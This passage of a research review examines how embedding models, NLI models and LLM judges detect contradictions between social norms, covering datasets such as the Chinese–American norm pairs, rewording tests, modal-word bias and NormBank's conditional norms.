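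NormSage took its embeddings from BERT, a language model, without training it further to compare sentences. Without that training, BERT is poor at the task. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), similarity scores from averaged BERT embeddings had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings, lower than the correlation for GloVe, a simpler set of word vectors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT's scores depend too heavily on shared wording. They had a correlation of −0.50 with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, compared with −0.25 for human ratings. The opposite statements "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" are very close by that measure.

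Newer embedding models have the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models rated the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated the two equally. With NormSage's cut-off of 0.95, a program would have deleted the negation when using three of the models, and the paraphrase when using none.

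That was a single headline, and the models did better on a larger set. For sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation was in 77% of cases. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which negating one of two similar regulatory sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

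Opinions are closer to moral norms than headlines are. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, report that embedding models give very similar vectors to opposing opinions on the same topic. They also cite evidence that the models often fail to match paraphrases such as "I am not guilty" and "I am innocent". A duplicate filter could therefore delete an opposing norm and keep a reworded one.

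Further training can make embeddings more sensitive to whether a sentence supports or opposes a claim. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked models for arguments either supporting or attacking a claim. The best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned arguments for the wrong side 39.7% of the time, and training reduced this to 2%. On another test set, though, the same training increased arguments that took the requested side but concerned a different claim, from 5.6% to 12.9% of results.

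One recent result is more reassuring about duplicate removal. In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit. They paraphrased both sentences by translating them into German and back, then used cosine similarity to measure which original sentence was closer to each paraphrase. The contradictory sentence was closer in only 1.2% of cases. This makes cosine similarity useless for finding contradictions, but a duplicate filter needs the agreeing sentence to be closer.

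The result may not extend to norms that differ by a "not", because only 1% of the test cases added or removed a negation. Most changed a number, and the paraphrases had to keep every number and capitalised word of the original. The ranking also doesn't show whether the contradictory sentences would have fallen below a fixed cut-off such as 0.95.

Lovén and colleagues measured wrongful merging directly, again with factual claims. Their test set had 104 pairs, of which 78 should have stayed separate, including 26 contradictions. When the program merged every pair with a similarity of at least 0.90, it wrongly merged 7 of the 78. When an NLI model also blocked merges between contradictory claims, it wrongly merged only 1. The six pairs the NLI model kept apart were probably contradictions, which would be almost a quarter of the 26. NormSage's higher cut-off would presumably merge fewer pairs,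 but its embeddings are weaker.

Norms that oppose each other in different words are more likely to survive duplicate removal. In Lovén and colleagues' example, a rule that customer data must be retained for seven years and a rule that it must be deleted after two have a similarity of 0.86, which is too low for a merge. Pairs that differ only by a "not" are most at risk. Ichida and Meneguzzi's results on contracts suggest that these pairs are also the easiest for NLI models to classify, so duplicate removal may delete conflicts that the next step would have caught. Running the NLI model on each suspected duplicate before deleting it would prevent many of these losses, and would add little computation because few pairs are that similar.

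## Chinese and American norms: comparing judgments of the same situation

NormSage paired norms from two cultures without checking that they were about the same thing. *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023) matches the situations first and then compares the norms. The American norms are rules-of-thumb from *Social Chemistry 101*, and the Chinese norms come from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site with over 101 million monthly users. The dataset contains 3,069 pairs of social norms, each with a situation, a label and a written explanation, and people checked every label.

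### Matching the situations

Two norms can look opposed when they only apply to different circumstances. CH-Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Yamagishi and colleagues that Japanese people's preference for conformity disappeared in private. Norms taken from public and private behaviour might therefore seem contradictory even within one country.

To find matching situations, the team translated the situations in *Social Chemistry 101* into Chinese, entered each one in Zhihu's search and saved the top 100 questions. They collected answers to 508,681 different questions. Many of the questions were poor matches because the search favoured those that mentioned the same people or things over those that described the same situation.

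The team then used XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to compute comparable embeddings of the English situations and the Chinese questions. They matched situations to questions one to one and kept the 3,069 matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.895. In a random sample of 100 matches, about 80% were correct, so the true figure for all the matches could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

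If the 80% figure is right, about 600 of the pairs compare norms about different situations. The team kept these pairs as examples of unrelated norms. They did not report how many good matches fell below the cut-off.

Matching greatly reduces the number of comparisons. The 1,173 distinct American norms and 6,566 distinct Chinese norms could have formed 7.7 million pairs.

### Disagreement that disappears during extraction

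For each matched question, CH-Wang and colleagues used only the answer with the most upvotes, reasoning that social norms are the most widely accepted judgments. GPT-3 then turned this answer into rules-of-thumb in English, guided by two answers the team had annotated by hand.

Taking the top answer can hide a nearly even split. Suppose 510 people upvote an answer that tells a student to report a cheating classmate, and 490 upvote one that tells the student to keep quiet. The program extracts norms only from the first answer, so its output is the same as if everyone had agreed. Majority voting is also one way to settle conflicts that have been flagged, but here it discards the second answer before any conflict can be flagged.

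Individual crowd workers wrote the American norms, so those norms did not go through a similar vote. A pair may therefore compare the most popular answer on Zhihu with one American's opinion.

The extraction prompt can also hide disagreement, because it requires the norms from a text to be "complete, correct, different, not contradicting with each other, inferable from text". If an answer described a conflict between students' duty to be honest with their teachers and their duty to be loyal to their friends, GPT-3 might drop or soften one of the norms to meet this requirement.

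The instruction may sometimes help by encouraging the model to keep a norm's conditions. The prompt's example, an answer about respecting one's elders, includes the norm that it is impolite to confront elders directly even when they are wrong, and the norm that it is appropriate to argue with them in private. The words "in private" make the two compatible. But the prompt contains no request for conditions, and the paper does not compare the norms extracted with and without the instruction.

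Both choices are defensible in a study of differences between cultures, but they mean the dataset can't be used to estimate how often norms within Chinese culture contradict each other. Researchers looking for contradictions within a collection would do better to extract norms from several answers and delete the instruction.

The dataset can also lose disagreements when the program pairs the norms. For each American norm and situation, GPT-3 selects only the most relevant Chinese norm. If that norm agrees with the American one and the second most relevant Chinese norm disagrees, the dataset records only the agreement. Of the 6,566 Chinese norms, 2,273 appear in the final pairs.

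### GPT-3's labels and the corrections

After choosing a Chinese norm, GPT-3 labeled the pair and wrote a short justification. If it found no relevant Chinese norm, the program picked one at random and labeled the pair "no relation". Three authors, each with at least ten years' experience of both cultures, then checked and edited the results together.

| Final label | Pairs | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
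| Contradiction | 432 | 14% | The norms express opposite attitudes |
| Entailment | 1,059 | 35% | The norms express similar attitudes |
| No relation | 1,578 | 51% | The situations differ, or no extracted Chinese norm is relevant |

A "no relation" label does not mean that the annotators found two relevant norms compatible. Contradictions make up 29% of the 1,491 pairs that remain when the "no relation" pairs are excluded.

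Even with those pairs included, one pair in seven is a contradiction, a far higher share than in an unfiltered collection. At that share, a detector with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 11.3% would have a precision of about 57%, compared with 11% on the 5,000 filtered pairs in the earlier example of 1,000 norms. Good precision on this dataset would therefore be weak evidence of good precision on norms whose situations nobody has matched.

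The annotators corrected both GPT-3's label and its explanation in 38.1% of cases, or about 1,170 pairs, and rewrote only the explanation in another 3.0%. They also found that GPT-3 had invented norms in around 5% of cases.

The 38.1% is an error rate over all three labels, not the share of GPT-3's contradiction flags that were wrong. Even if GPT-3 correctly flagged all 432 contradictions, the share of its flags that were right could range from 27%, if every error was a false contradiction flag, to 100%, if every error confused entailment with no relation. CH-Wang and colleagues do not say which labels the annotators changed, so the precision of the flags is unknown. Some corrections probably reflect bad matches between situations rather than bad judgments about norms, because the annotators labeled pairs "no relation" when their situations differed.

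The corrected labels may also contain errors. The annotators saw GPT-3's answer before giving their own, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced them. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the paper does not report how often they agreed beforehand.

### Could one person hold both norms?

The prompt defines a contradiction as two norms that express opposite attitudes towards an action or belief in a given situation. In one of the paper's examples, a student tells a teacher that a classmate cheated on a test. The American norm is "It's wrong to be a tattle-tale," and the Chinese norm is "It is not wrong to report a cheating student to the teacher." According to the written explanation, the first disapproves of telling on a classmate and the second is neutral about it. The contradiction label therefore applies when one norm prohibits an action and the other only permits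 it, as well as when the other approves of it.

Whether one person could consistently hold both norms depends on what they mean by "tattle-tale". For many people, the word describes someone who reports trivial offences or enjoys getting others into trouble. They can think that tattling is wrong and that reporting a cheat is fine. A person who counts every report to a teacher as tattling cannot consistently hold both, because the same report would be both wrong and not wrong.

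An American crowd worker wrote the rule about tattle-tales for a situation in which a student reports someone for cheating, so the worker presumably considered the report tattling. If so, the two norms conflict. Without the situation, there would be much less reason to read the rule this way.

Yet some of the models tested on the dataset seem to have judged the norms without the situation. The prompt that CH-Wang and colleagues print for one model, DREAM, contains the two norms and a question about their relationship, but not the situation. The sample question in *Reasoning in Conversation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also leaves it out. The question asks how an American norm that people should love their family relates to a Chinese norm against being mad at a younger sister because she is younger. A careful reader could answer "entailment" or "no relation", and knowing the situation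 might help them choose.

Other contradictions in the paper are less convincing. In one pair, asking for your money back is acceptable under the American norm, while asking directly is impolite under the Chinese norm. A person can follow both norms by hinting that they want the money back.

The example of a contradiction in GPT-3's prompt has a similar problem. The American norm is that you should attend your friend's wedding. The Chinese norm is that if you cannot attend or send a gift, "your friend will understand and not hold it against you." The prompt labels this a contradiction because the Chinese norm is "more neutral". But the Chinese norm applies only to people who cannot come, and many people believe both that guests should make the effort and that friends should forgive those who can't. The norms would contradict each other only if one made attendance optional for people who are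 able to go.

This example encourages GPT-3 to label a difference in strictness as a contradiction and to overlook the word "if". The annotators corrected many labels, but the paper does not mention giving them a stricter definition of contradiction. Some of the 432 contradictions are therefore probably false alarms, if a contradiction means that two norms give incompatible guidance. Nobody seems to have counted how many.

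The looser definition makes sense for comparing cultures, since it is interesting when one culture disapproves of something the other tolerates. A developer who needs to know which rules cannot go into the same rule set would have to recheck the 432 pairs.

### Cultural difference or ordinary disagreement?

Even a real conflict in the dataset may not reflect a difference between the two cultures. CH-Wang and colleagues raise this problem under the heading of value pluralism, writing that several norms usually bear on a situation and often contradict each other. The annotators checked that the labels matched real differences between the cultures, but the researchers concede that no annotator can know every norm.

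The pair about tattle-tales shows the difficulty, because the dataset may have paired one side of an American argument with the other side of a Chinese one. According to Forbes and colleagues, *Social Chemistry 101* also contains a norm that people should report crimes. Cheating on a test is not a crime, but an American defending the student who reported it could appeal to a similar idea. Presumably many Chinese students also dislike classmates who inform on others.

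For a comparison within one culture, researchers could take norms from two Zhihu answers to the same question, label the pairs in the same way and measure what percentage contradict each other. If the figure were close to 29%, the contradictions between American and Chinese norms would be weak evidence of a cultural difference. CH-Wang and colleagues leave disagreement within each culture to future work and suggest studying it with answers that have fewer upvotes.

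The two groups of writers differ in more than nationality. Over 80% of Zhihu's users are middle class, while 47% of the American crowd workers described themselves as middle class. Zhihu also moderates posts under Chinese censorship law, which may remove some opinions altogether.

In the paper, contradictions were slightly more common in situations about separation, family discord and the loss of family ties, which fits earlier research on the importance of close relationships in Chinese society. But the correlations were only 0.06 or 0.07, so these topics explain less than 1% of the variation. The team also tested ten topics for situations and ten for norms, and with that many tests, one result might reach significance by chance.

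### Model scores, then and since

CH-Wang and colleagues tested several models on 768 of the pairs, 114 of them contradictions. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but they still show how much general NLI training helped with social norms. One version of the language model T5 was trained on 549,367 pairs from e-SNLI, a copy of SNLI with written explanations. Another was trained on about 2,000 of the norm pairs. A third model, FLAN-T5, had been trained on many tasks, including e-SNLI, and was given ten examples of norm pairs in its prompt.

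The table gives F1 for each label, in percent. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the three scores, so contradictions count as much as the more common labels. The first row is the calculated score for random guessing. The calculation assumes that the test counts for entailment and no relation are swapped in an appendix to the paper, because as printed they disagree with the main text.

| Model | Contradiction | Entailment | No relation | Macro F1 |
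|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21 | 33 | 41 | 31 |
| FLAN-T5 | 13.56 | 1.36 | 62.62 | 25.85 |
| T5 trained on e-SNLI | 35.63 | 21.28 | 43.54 | 33.48 |
| T5 trained on norm pairs | 47.0 | 56.6 | 59.97 | 54.52 |

The model trained on general NLI data was barely better than guessing overall. It learned something useful about contradictions but did worse than chance on entailment. One likely reason is that the dataset defines entailment differently. In ordinary NLI, "You should be proud of people and not jealous of them" implies that you should not be jealous of your best friend, but the reverse does not hold. In this dataset, the two norms count as entailment in either order because both are against jealousy. Training on the norm pairs raised the entailment score by 35 points and the contradiction score by only 11.

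An F1 of 47.0 on contradictions is still low. The paper does not report precision and recall separately, but if they were equal, the model would have found about 54 of the 114 contradictions and raised about 60 false alarms.

Of the two larger models that CH-Wang and colleagues tried, only GPT-4 beat the T5 model trained on norm pairs. In an appendix, they report a macro F1 of 62.85 for GPT-4 and 52.21 for GPT-3.5. They expected good scores, partly because a related model had generated the data.

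Later papers have reused the dataset to compare ways of prompting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks*, tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. It scored 45.31 when asked directly. Its best score, 66.79, came with three worked examples and a prompt that let it choose between answering directly, playing a role such as an expert, and simulating a discussion. Prompting alone changed the score by more than 20 points, which makes it hard to compare scores across papers. *Reasoning in Conversation* also gives GPT-4's score as 54.52, which is actually the score of the T5 model trained on norm pairs.

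Scores are much higher when the model also receives the written explanation, but they are a misleading measure of detection. An explanation that begins "Both norms express disapproval" practically states the label, and a detector working on new norms would not have an explanation. With explanations, the best GPT-4 result rose to 79.89. In a similar test by CH-Wang and colleagues, a trained model's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 96.1%, which they take as a sign that the explanations are good.

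No published study appears to have tested a 2026 model on this dataset, and neither of the later papers scores contradictions separately, so it is unknown how well a current LLM judge would find them. On other data, language models underestimate how much everyday norms vary between cultures, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). A judge that relied on its own assumptions about two cultures might therefore miss conflicts between their norms. Giving it the extracted norms together with their situation would reduce that risk.

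## Rewording tests: when the verdict changes but the meaning does not

On the Chinese and American norm pairs, changing only the prompt moved GPT-4's score by more than 20 points. The wording of the norms can matter too. A detector that finds a contradiction between "It's rude to arrive late" and "Arriving late is fine" should also find one if the second norm reads "There's nothing wrong with turning up late." A rewording test measures how often the verdict changes when a norm is reworded but keeps its meaning.

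No published study appears to have run this test on pairs of norms. The evidence comes from general sentence pairs and from related tasks, such as deciding whether a new fact supports a norm or whether a sentence expresses an obligation.

### How the test works

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six NLI models on general sentence pairs. For each model, the test has four steps:

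1. Keep only the pairs that the model labels correctly.
2. Ask another language model, FLAN-T5-XL, to rephrase the hypothesis without changing its meaning.
3. Accept a paraphrase only if the tested model judges that it and the original hypothesis entail each other. Continue until there are five.
4. Replace the hypothesis with each paraphrase in turn, and count the pair as changed if at least one of the five gets a different label.

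For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face," so it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face."

All six models were trained on MultiNLI. Arakelyan and colleagues tested them on other MultiNLI pairs, on SNLI and on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, a collection people wrote to fool NLI models. The table shows the percentage of pairs whose verdict changed, averaged over the six models.

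| Test set | All pairs | Entailment pairs | Neutral pairs | Contradiction pairs | Contradictions that became entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 12.9 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| SNLI | 16.5 | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 44.6 | 29.2 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 48.5 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 48.2 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 46.5 | 16.4 |

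The figures for Adversarial NLI are less alarming than they look, because the models labelled only 27% to 53% of the original pairs correctly. Guessing would get about a third right, so many of the correct labels were probably luck. The other two sets are better evidence of how rewording affects verdicts that a model had some basis for.

BART-large, the type of model that Fung and colleagues ran on norms from different cultures, changed its label on 12.4% of the MultiNLI pairs and 15.5% of the SNLI pairs. DistilBART, a compressed version, did worse, at 16.8% and 23.7%. Increasing model size helped only a little, and the largest DeBERTa model was no better than the middle-sized one on MultiNLI and slightly worse on SNLI.

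These rates count a pair if any of its five paraphrases changes the label, so the rate for a single paraphrase can be lower. For MultiNLI contradictions, it is between 2.2%, if only one paraphrase changes the label in each affected pair, and 11.2%, if all five do.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that more than half of the changed labels switched to their logical opposite. This figure is misleading because it includes every neutral pair that changed, even though neutral has no opposite. Only about a third of the changed MultiNLI contradictions became entailments. The distinction hardly matters for contradiction detection, because a pair relabeled as either entailment or neutral is no longer flagged.

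The changed neutral pairs may matter more, since any that became contradictions would be false alarms. The paper does not report how many did. If just one in ten did, at least one rewording would produce a false alarm for 1.4% of the neutral pairs in MultiNLI, more than the 1% rate in the earlier example of 1,000 norms.

### Who checks the meaning?

In the third step, the tested model approves its own paraphrases. This is a fair test of self-consistency, because a model that treats two hypotheses as equivalent should not give them different labels. Its approval is weaker evidence that the meaning stayed the same, because a model that misses a difference in meaning will still approve the paraphrase. For example, a model that treats "should" and "must" as interchangeable would accept a paraphrase that turns advice into an obligation.

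Two annotators compared 100 of the paraphrases with the originals and judged 99% of them equivalent. With so small a sample, the true share of faulty paraphrases could still be as high as 5%. Faulty paraphrases are presumably the most likely to change a label, so they could account for a noticeable part of the changes. Checking the paraphrases that changed a label would have been more informative.

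The self-check can also make a model look more stable than it is, because it discards every paraphrase that the model fails to recognise as equivalent, and those may be the ones the model handles worst. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) considered checking their paraphrases with NLI models but found the models too strict, so one author read every paraphrase instead.

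Later studies separate rewriting from checking. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), one model rewrites a scientific sentence, and a model from a different family checks whether the new sentence is broader, narrower or the same in scope. The rewriter must keep the claim's population, conditions and modality the same. These instructions would suit norms well, since dropping a condition from a norm can create a false contradiction.

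The human annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) accept differences in tone and emphasis as long as the facts of a scientific claim stay the same. Tests on norms would need a stricter standard, because a change in emphasis can turn a suggestion into a duty.

### What share of errors comes from wording?

Srikanth and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that gets a problem wrong has failed to solve it or only stumbled over the phrasing. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. For each problem, θ is the share of its phrasings that the model gets right. The probability that the model is either right on both or wrong on both of two phrasings of the same problem is

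*P*_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)],

where E is the average over all problems. If *A* is the overall accuracy, the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording is

E[θ(1 − θ)] / [*A*(1 − *A*)].

Suppose a model answers five problems, each in five phrasings, and gets 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2 phrasings right. Its accuracy is 20 out of 25, or 80%. The value of θ(1 − θ) is 0 for the first three problems and 0.24 for the other two, which averages 0.096. *P*_C is therefore 1 − 0.192, or about 0.81, and wording accounts for 0.096 / 0.16, or 60%, of the variation. If the model had instead got every phrasing of four problems right and every phrasing of the fifth wrong, its accuracy would still be 80%, but *P*_C would be 1 and wording would account for none of the variation.

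Unlike the count by Arakelyan and colleagues, this measure covers changes in both directions, including those from a wrong answer to a right one.

A quarter of the problems concern social norms. Each combines a rule-of-thumb from *Social Chemistry 101* with a new fact, and the model must decide whether the fact strengthens or weakens the rule. One problem pairs "It's okay to cancel an job interview" with "You are too lazy to get out of bed." The researchers accepted "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" as a paraphrase of the fact and rejected a version in which the person feels sick. The rule-of-thumb keeps its original wording, and the model never compares two norms.

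The table gives the results for these social-norm problems. Accuracy and *P*_C come from the paper, which adjusts them because the sample contained unusually many difficult problems. The last column follows from the formula.

| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases | *P*_C | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.9% | 78.5% | 43% |
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 91.9% | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 78.6% | 83.7% | 48% |
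| GPT-3 Curie | 53.0% | 90.9% | 18% |

For the two stronger models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, wording explains between a third and a half of the variation. Consistency alone is no reason to trust a verdict, since a detector that labeled every pair a contradiction would have a perfect *P*_C. GPT-3 Curie is almost as consistent as RoBERTa but barely more accurate than chance.

Some of the measured inconsistency may be reasonable, because Srikanth and colleagues use looser paraphrases than Arakelyan and colleagues do. They require a paraphrase to keep the correct answer the same, but not every detail. On another part of the dataset, for example, they count "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount."

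On three of the four parts of the dataset, all except the social norms, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, which varied more in vocabulary and grammar. Tests that use only machine paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much wording affects verdicts on norms written by many different people.

### "Must", "should" and "may"

Norms depend heavily on a few modal words, and models can give those words too much weight. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run". They asked language models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it expressed an obligation. GPT-4o labelled 2% of the plain sentences deontic and 98% of those with a modal word. On average, the models labelled 86% of sentences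 with "must" deontic, compared with 79% for "should" and 64% for "have to".

People react to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale up to 5, 100 participants rated the obligation in everyday sentences at 1.90 on average without "must" and 3.33 with it. GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

Adding "must" to a sentence changes what it says, so this was not a pure rewording test. Someone who says "I must say good-bye to my kids every day" may well feel obliged to, and a linguist could call the sentence deontic on grammar alone. Some of the bias also depended on the question. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o's answer was yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a modal word. Four labelled examples and a request to reason first reduced the average rate of yes answers to sentences with modal words from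 88% to 28%.

The finding matters for norm pairs because many rules-of-thumb contain "should". One of the study's examples is "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party," which Park and colleagues label as not an obligation. That norm contradicts "It's fine to come to dinner without flowers" only if the judge reads it as an obligation rather than a suggestion.

The bias may or may not carry over to judgments of conflict. Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, such as a family emergency on the morning of a promised volunteer shift. When they asked whether the person still had to comply, modal words made no consistent difference to the answers. But these scenarios set an obligation against circumstances rather than against another norm.

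Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow the logic of obligation and permission. They used the rule that obligation implies permission and its contrapositive, that what is not permitted is not obligatory (¬P(*a*) implies ¬O(*a*)). Without worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o accepted the contrapositive in all 60 problems but the original rule in only 57%.

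Part of the gap comes from how the test expresses permission. When a premise said that people must look after their health, GPT-4o did not infer that they "can choose to" do so, and its output gave the reason that this phrase makes the action optional. That reading is sensible, and the same ambiguity made "may" difficult in contracts. But the test also used four other phrases for permission, including "permitted" and "allowed", so "can choose to" may not explain all the errors.

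GPT-4o also sometimes failed to recognize two wordings of the same prohibition. "You are not permitted to litter" implies "It is mandatory not to litter," but the model accepted inferences of this form only 72% of the time, and 32% when asked to reason step by step. Worked examples raised the figure to 90%. A judge that rejects such inferences could treat two wordings of the same norm as different norms.

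Content also affected accuracy, even when the logic was the same. Across all the obligation and permission problems, GPT-4o was 94% accurate when the statements fitted common sense and 72% accurate when they did not, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children." A judge may therefore be least reliable on unusual norms, which are the most likely to conflict with the rest of a collection.

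Newer models still make some of these errors. *DeonticBench* (2026) tested eleven models on applying statutes and policies to cases, and all struggled with the hard problems. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models knew which facts to check for a violation of the rule "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door." Only three of nine open-weight models correctly chose the sunny day and the guard leaving. Both studies test how well models apply rules, but not whether they can detect a contradiction between two rules.

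### Several rules-of-thumb from one model

Rewording can also affect which norms end up in a collection. For *SaGE* (unrelated to the similarly named system for company guidelines), Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions. Nine models answered every version of every question, and two OpenAI models did so for only a tenth of the questions. A language model then inferred a rule-of-thumb from each question and answer.

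If wording made no difference, the five rules for a question would be nearly the same. The study scores their similarity using embeddings, and more consistent models score higher. Llama 2 13B had the highest score for the rules, 0.575, and GPT-4 scored 0.438. These scores are useful mainly for ranking the models, because the printed formula, taken literally, gives five identical rules a score of at least 2, yet every published score is below 1.

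Testing at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, gives better evidence that wording was responsible. When researchers repeated the same question, answers became less consistent as the temperature rose, but when they paraphrased it, consistency was about the same at every temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore does not remove differences caused by wording.

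Rules can produce a low score without contradicting each other. "Be honest with your friends" and "Consider your friends' feelings" are different but compatible, while two opposite rules can have very similar embeddings. Some of the variation may also come from the model that inferred the rules, as Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge.

A program that extracts norms by questioning a model could collect different rules just by rewording the question. If a detector flagged two of these rules as contradictory, the conflict would come from the model's sensitivity to wording, not from a disagreement between people. A system that settles conflicts by majority might also count each paraphrase as a separate vote. Giving GPT-3.5 a rule-of-thumb to follow raised its score from 0.438 to 0.548, so a fixed rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

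### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Small models remain sensitive to wording. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually answer reworded questions more consistently, though still not perfectly.

The result closest to norms comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which asks LLM judges whether an AI agent's behaviour complies with a written policy. In one case, an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". The two phrases mean the same thing, so the verdict should not have changed. This is one selected case, and the judge compared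 conduct with a rule rather than two rules with each other.

A changed verdict can also be random, since a judge may answer differently when given the same prompt twice. To account for this, *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how often each of 25 LLM judges gives the same verdict after a prompt is reworded, then subtracts how often it does so when the prompt is repeated unchanged. Rewording reduced agreement for almost every judge and task, and the drop was usually largest for judgments of a text's coherence.

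Two other studies found no clear effect from rewording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) had judges identify the step at which a task went wrong, then reworded the reasoning at that step. GPT-4.1 was right in 174 of 285 cases before the change and 178 after it, and Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 167 before and 168 after. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and found no reliable overall shift in the choices of four models. These overall results can stay the same while individual verdicts change in opposite directions, and a person reviewing flags needs to know about the individual verdicts.

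A rewording test cannot detect the opposite error, in which the verdict stays the same although the meaning has changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small edits to 30 moral scenarios to change their meaning. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and −0.32 to someone who pays them off before buying food for their children. GPT-4o-mini rated the two at 3.70 and 3.81. To catch this error in a contradiction detector, a test would also need pairs in which a small edit creates or removes a real conflict.

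## NormBank and δ-Rules-of-Thumb: judgments that reverse with the setting

Suppose a program extracted norms from the two scenarios about paying off debts and stored them as "It's good to pay off your debts first" and "It's wrong to pay off your debts first," leaving out that the second person put paying debts before feeding their children. A detector would have good reason to flag this pair, yet both norms may be right. Each holds by default in the circumstances its writer had in mind, and stops applying when someone adds a relevant detail.

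### Defeasible inference

Logicians call a conclusion defeasible if new information can weaken or overturn it. If you know that Tweety is a bird, you can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, until you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues built an NLI dataset around this idea in *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020). To the premise and hypothesis they add a third sentence, the update, which must be consistent with the premise. An update is a weakener if it would make the hypothesis seem less likely to a person, and a strengthener if it would make it seem more likely.

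Ordinary NLI gives each pair of premise and hypothesis one fixed label, so it can't represent how new information changes a judgment. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), the premise is "A group of people sitting around a rectangular table" and the hypothesis is that they are having a work meeting. The label is neutral because the premise neither implies a meeting nor rules one out. Learning that the people are toddlers makes a meeting much less likely, but the label for the original pair stays the same.

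Part of the dataset uses norms from *Social Chemistry 101*. Crowd workers completed a norm with "especially if..." (a strengthener) and "unless..." (a weakener). For example, the norm that you should help your family with funeral expenses becomes stronger if they have asked you to chip in, and weaker if you can't afford it. The 9,854 norms have 46,434 weakeners, or almost five each. Other workers labelled 85% of the weakeners and 90% of the strengtheners as intended.

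A weakener can work in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between a rebutting defeater, which gives a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, and an undercutting defeater, which gives a reason to doubt that the usual inference works in this case. For the norm "Keep your promises," finding an injured stranger on the way to a promised meeting is a rebutting defeater, because the promise still counts but competes with the stranger's need for help. Learning that the promise was made at gunpoint is an undercutting defeater, because such a promise was arguably never binding. Only the first case is a real conflict between norms, and a detector that receives bare sentences cannot distinguish the two cases.

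### Storing a norm with its conditions

A rule-of-thumb has to fit any conditions into its one sentence, whereas *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) records conditions in separate slots. It contains 155,000 norms, each about a behaviour in a setting, such as a restaurant or a classroom. Further conditions can specify the environment (the country, the time of day, the noise level), a person's role, their attributes (such as age) and what else they are doing. A norm has 2.63 conditions on average.

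Ziems and colleagues wanted contrasting cases, so they started from the behaviour instead of a story. GPT-3 suggested roles and behaviours for each setting. Crowd workers in the United States then described circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient checking in, but these conditions don't cover a patient rinsing after a filling.

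The paper's example of soda shows why the conditions have to stay together.

| Behaviour | Conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking soda | The person is working | Okay |
| Drinking soda | The person is a waiter | Okay |
| Drinking soda | The person is a waiter and is working | Not okay |

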